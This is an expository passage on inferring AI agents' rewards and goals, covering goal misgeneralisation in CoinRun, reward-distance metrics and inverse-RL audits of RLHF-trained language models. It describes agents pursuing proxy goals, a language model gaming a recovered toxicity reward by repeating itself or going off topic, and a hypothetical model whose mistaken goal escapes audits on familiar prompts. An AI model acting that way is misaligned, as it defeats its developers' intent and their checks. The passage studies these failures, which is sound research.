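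Further tests showed that the agent had no single goal. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how valuable each situation is. On 950 images from the game, the critic's values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's values peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. Although the reward was for the coin, the critic gave high values to the area near the wall and the actor kept moving right. An observer who sees only behaviour can estimate the actor's goal but not the critic's.

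### What the training record leaves open

Inferring the reward from the agent's updates would not have revealed the problem while the coin stayed at the end of the level. In every training level, a reward of 10 for touching the coin and a reward of 10 for reaching the end are given at practically the same moment, so they produce the same return for each trajectory and therefore the same updates. Neither more recordings from these levels nor perfect knowledge of the learning rule would distinguish the two rewards.

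Langosco and colleagues compare this to a known ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, in which two rewards look alike only because the observer has not yet seen a situation where they lead to different behaviour. A new level with the coin placed elsewhere can therefore distinguish a reward for getting the coin from a reward for reaching the end of the level.

In another of their experiments, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, earning a reward only for the chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

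Potential-based shaping can help explain this mistake. Suppose opening a chest gives a reward of 1, and let the shaping function $f$ be minus the number of keys the agent holds. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, shaping adds about 1 when the agent picks up a key and subtracts about 1 when it uses one. The shaped reward is therefore about 1 per key and almost nothing per chest. The two rewards lead to nearly the same behaviour as long as every key ends up opening a chest, as most could in the training mazes. In the test mazes many keys are left over, so the two rewards lead to different behaviour. An observer who recovered the key reward from training would have made an error that did harm only in the test mazes.

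### A comparison where the goals diverge

The observer can distinguish the training reward from the agent's goal only by watching the agent both act and learn in levels where the candidate reward functions favor different actions.

1. Freeze the trained policy, place the agent in levels with randomly placed coins, and infer a goal from what it does.
2. Let the agent resume training in those levels, and infer a reward from its updates.
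3. Test both estimates on further levels. The goal should predict what the frozen agent does, and the training reward should predict how new updates change it.

Suppose a level forks, with the coin on one branch and the end of the level on the other. The frozen agent takes the branch to the end 95% of the time. After one update it does so 93% of the time. An observer who treats the first policy as that of an entropy-regularised expert with a temperature of 1 infers that the end is better by $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9. If the learner follows the multiplicative rule with a step size of 1, the observer can infer from the log-ratio of the new policy to the old that the coin is better by about 0.36. Both answers are right, because the agent still usually heads for the end, but its reward is making it choose the coin more often. An observer who wrongly assumed a soft policy improvement would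 infer from the update that the end is better by about 2.6, and would miss the disagreement between the agent's behaviour and its reward.

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues carried out the frozen part of this comparison by watching what the agent did, without fitting a reward. In a separate test on a 20-by-20 grid, they did infer goals. They gave each candidate goal $R$ a prior probability $\eta(R)$ and updated it on a trajectory $\tau$:

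$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\, \eta(R)$$

One study compared how well an agent's trajectories fitted two kinds of policy, one that heads for some square and one that reacts mechanically to whatever is in front of the agent. A scripted policy that walked reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. One that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorised path had a probability of 0.07. It makes sense to run this check before inferring a reward, because inverse reinforcement learning can return one even for a policy that has no goal.

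The learning part of the comparison is harder. An agent that ignores coins touches few of them, so its first updates in the new levels contain little evidence about the reward. PPO also calculates its updates partly from the critic's values, so the observer might at first recover a mixture of the coin reward and the high value the critic assigns to the wall.

Some of an agent's updates may not come from a reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on the usual levels of the game CoinRun, then kept learning in the test levels without any reward information. It reportedly learned to go for the coin. An observer who assumed that a reward drove those later updates would have inferred a reward that the agent never received.

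### Whether a reward becomes the agent's aim

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent without becoming its aim. The way policy-gradient training works makes this plausible. Each step uses the reward to set how strongly to reinforce the actions the agent took, and it strengthens whatever in the network made those actions likely. In CoinRun, that could be a response to the coin, to the wall or to open space on the right. As long as all three lead to the coin, the update can strengthen any of them, and it doesn't require the network to represent the reward.

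Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues had discussed a more specific possibility, that the trained network itself searches for actions that do well on its own objective. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralisation does not require such a search, and they do not claim that their agents perform one.

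A training reward still predicts where further training will push the policy, whatever the agent is aiming at. Experiments in CoinRun provide good evidence for this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the tests. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Someone could have predicted the direction of both changes from knowing that the reward was for the coin, but not from knowing only that the original agent went right.

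However, these agents saw varied levels throughout training, so the results do not show how quickly a settled habit would change. The reward can also be slow to change an agent's behavior. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a region around the top right corner and made the region larger from one experiment to the next. Agents relied on the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large, although the cheese was often elsewhere in the region.

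The reply also assumes that training continues. If a developer stops training the CoinRun agent and releases it, the coin reward no longer affects the agent, which keeps running to the right. The training reward is therefore a better guide than the goal to what an agent will learn, but a worse guide to what it will do if nobody trains it further.

### Stricter tests than retraining

The usual retraining test checks only whether a recovered reward leads to a good policy in the environment where the observer collected the data. A *reward distance* instead compares two reward functions directly, ignoring differences due to shaping or scale. Two such distances, EPIC (Gleave et al., 2020) and STARC (Skalse et al., 2023), convert each reward to a standard form that shaping cannot change, remove its scale, and measure the remaining difference.

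One suitable standard form uses a fixed reference policy $\pi$ with value function $V^\pi$:

$$c(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the reference policy's average. Shaping with $f$ leaves the advantage unchanged. It adds $f(s)$ to both the reward and $V^\pi(s)$, and these cancel because the advantage subtracts $V^\pi(s)$. It also subtracts $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')]$ from the reward and adds the same amount to the discounted value of the next state, so these cancel too.

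In the earlier example, a learner moves from A to B or C, and one action in B gives a reward of 1. With a reference policy that chooses evenly, the standard form of the true reward is 0.225 for moving to B and −0.225 for moving to C. In B it is 0.5 for the rewarded action and −0.5 for the other, and in C it is zero. The reward recovered with the full formula has the same standard form, so the distance between the two rewards is zero even though their raw numbers differ. If the observer leaves out the divergence term, the values for the moves from A shrink to about ±0.127. After both sets of values are scaled to length 1, the distance from the true reward is 0.17, compared with 2 for opposite rewards.

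This calculation requires the environment's dynamics. EPIC doesn't need them because it averages over a chosen distribution of states and actions, but it may give weight to transitions that could never happen. With either method, the distance depends on which states the comparison covers. On CoinRun's training levels alone, the coin reward and the end-of-level reward are practically the same function, so their distance would be close to zero.

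Transfer to new dynamics is a more practical test. The worst shortfall that Villin and colleagues measured in their experiments can be written as

$$\max_{P}\; \Big[V_P^{\star}(r^*) - V_P^{\pi_P(\hat r)}(r^*)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is an environment, $r^*$ is the true reward, and $\pi_P(\hat r)$ is the best policy in $P$ for the recovered reward $\hat r$. The first term is the highest value any policy could reach under the true reward, and the second is the value that $\pi_P(\hat r)$ reaches. Because the test takes the maximum over environments, good results in most of them cannot offset a very poor result in one. The test would work the same way for a reward inferred from a learner's updates.

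A recovered coin reward would pass the transfer test, because new agents trained on it would collect coins wherever they lay. But it would wrongly predict that the original agent does the same. A reward for going right would predict the original agent's behaviour well but fail the test. A researcher therefore has to decide whether the estimate should describe the training reward or the agent's goal before choosing how to test it.

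Predicting the agent's later updates also tests the inferred training reward. This test is most informative if the environment changes between the updates used to fit the reward and those used to test it. If the coin is always at the end of the level, a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end predict the same updates, so both pass the test.

### Reconstructing the rewards of language models

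Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Several groups have tried to infer the reward from the language model's outputs.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, an early attempt to recover a language model's reward, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to make two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic. They paired toxic outputs from before this training with non-toxic outputs from after it, then trained a linear reward to score the later output in each pair higher. On 500 held-out comments, half of them toxic, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified 84.15% correctly, and the reward from the larger model classified 88.52% correctly.

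The recovered rewards matched the toxicity labels slightly better than the original training reward did. That makes them good toxicity detectors, but it also means they differ from the reward the researchers were trying to reconstruct, so agreement with the labels is an imperfect measure of success. The retraining results for the larger model are also weaker than they look, because the original reward produced little improvement to reproduce. The model's probability of producing toxic text fell from 23.65% to 22.16% under the original reward and to 22.29% under the recovered one. For the smaller model, it fell from 12.38% to 6.71% under the original reward and to 6.15% under the recovered one.

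Joselowitz and colleagues also found that eight rewards from different stages of the same fit performed about equally well but scored texts differently. Some heavily penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate a probability distribution over rewards. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on toxicity and helpfulness. On helpfulness, the recovered reward scored the trained model's answer higher in 72.5% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 72.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

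Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting point for the next. A language model retrained on the first round's toxicity reward learned to exploit it, avoiding toxic words by repeating itself, going off topic or breaking off. Retraining on rewards from later rounds avoided this problem and reduced toxicity about as much as retraining on the original reward. The distribution over rewards also became narrower, which they take as evidence that the rounds remove ambiguity. But in exact Bayesian inference, splitting the same data into rounds does not change the final distribution. If their one-round comparison used all the data, the extra narrowing must come from the approximation, and the narrower distribution may not be more accurate.

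In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) concentrate on pairs of replies that a recovered reward misjudges or scores almost equally. They report that the resulting reward works better for retraining than rewards recovered by standard methods. These pairs are useful because many different rewards can correctly rank an easy pair, such as an insult and a polite reply.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply the log-ratio idea to a whole training run. RLHF usually penalises a model for moving away from its starting policy $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best final policy for a reward $R$ is

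$$\pi_E(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. This is the multiplicative rule with the entire run treated as one update. Beigi and colleagues train a reward network to pick out one answer from the final model among four from the original. If the network gives the right answer a score of 2 and the others 0, it assigns the right answer a probability of 65%. The scores for any one prompt can all shift by the same amount without affecting this choice, much as shaping can shift the values in a state.

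Researchers trained Llama-2-7B on five known reward models and tried to recover each one. The recovered rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals and agreed with them on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs. Models retrained on the recovered rewards won 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons with the original RLHF models, as judged by GPT-4, where 50% would mean no difference. Imitating the RLHF model's answers gave a win rate of 38.5%, compared with 48.1% for training on the recovered reward. The recovered reward therefore captured something that imitation missed, at least with this amount of training.

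| Work | Models | What the observer tried to recover | Accuracy | Policies compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, 70M and 410M | Toxicity reward | 84.15% and 88.52% of comments | One before RLHF, one after |
| Bou and colleagues | Seven models, 70M to 8B | Toxicity and helpfulness rewards | 72.5% and 72.9% of helpfulness pairs | One before RLHF, one after |
| Beigi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Five known reward models | 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs | One before RLHF, one after |

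The percentages are not directly comparable, because the tasks and the standards of correctness differ. None of the three methods uses checkpoints from the middle of training. Bou and colleagues split data from the same two policies into five rounds, so the rounds are not five stages of learning. With such checkpoints, an observer could check whether the recovered reward drifts over training. Drift would suggest that the assumed update rule is wrong.

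The experiments by Bou and colleagues mainly show that a recovered reward resembles a known training reward on similar text. They do not show that the method can verify "what LLMs are truly trying to achieve", as the paper claims. On prompts like those used in training, the difference between the two models reflects the reward that drove the updates. The training reward never scored answers to very different prompts, so there the difference shows how the model generalised. A language model with a mistaken goal like the CoinRun agent's could pass a check on familiar prompts and reveal the goal only on unfamiliar ones. An auditor would learn more by fitting a separate reward on each set of prompts and looking for answers that the two rewards rank differently.

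### People who do not yet know what they like

With human learners, it can be unclear whether an inferred reward describes what a person believes she would enjoy or what she would actually enjoy. Suppose a viewer would enjoy 70% of documentaries and 50% of thrillers, but she has seen only two documentaries and enjoyed neither, which would happen 9% of the time. She now chooses thrillers. An observer who infers that she prefers thrillers is right about her current belief but wrong about which genre she would enjoy more.

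*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) defines the reward as what the person would experience, whether or not she knows it yet. In its model, a person repeatedly suggests one of several options to a robot. The robot picks an option, which may differ from her suggestion, and she sees its reward. The robot sees only her suggestions, not the rewards. Each option has a fixed average reward, so there is a best option for the robot to find even before the person knows which it is.

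An initial test of inference without assistance used simulated people who chose among four options. It measured how much seeing five choices changed the probability density that an observer gave to the true rewards. When a simulated person repeated any choice that had just been rewarded and otherwise switched, an observer who knew this rule raised the density by a factor of about 2.6. When the person used Thompson sampling, even an observer who knew this raised it by only 2%. An observer who assumed that the person already knew the best option, apart from occasional mistakes, lowered the density for three of the five kinds of learner, and in those cases would have done better to ignore the choices.

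Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this earlier work as concerned only with assistance, not with learning the reward. The earlier paper's theorems do concern assistance, but this description overlooks the inference test.

A wrong inference about what a person wants is more serious when a robot is assisting her, because its help affects what she learns next. Suppose a recommender always plays the genre that a viewer has requested most. If she would enjoy documentaries more but she and the recommender have both settled on thrillers, she sees no more documentaries and never discovers her mistake. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person who always requests whatever has seemed best so far can get stuck this way permanently. A robot can prevent this if the person requests the option with the best record more often than any other option. It should occasionally try every option,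 less and less often over time, and otherwise choose the one she has requested most.

The easiest people to help were not always the best learners. A person who stays after a success and switches after a failure never settles on the best option, but the robot can always tell from her next request whether the last choice succeeded. When the robot knew her rule, her total shortfall over 50 rounds was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner acting alone.

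A robot that modelled the wrong kind of learning could do harm. One simulated person usually chose the option with the best record but picked at random 10% of the time. A robot with the correct model of her learning raised her total reward by 2.13 over the 50 rounds. A robot that assumed Thompson sampling lowered it by 2.18, and one that assumed she already knew her preferences lowered it by 3.95. The simulated people were all simple computer policies, so which model would suit real people is an open question.

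The model also assumes that the person discovers a reward that already exists. Some tastes may instead form through exposure. A viewer might come to love documentaries because a recommender showed her many of them, and might have come to love musicals if it had shown her those. In that case the recommender has no fixed reward to infer, and what it shows her partly determines what she will later want.
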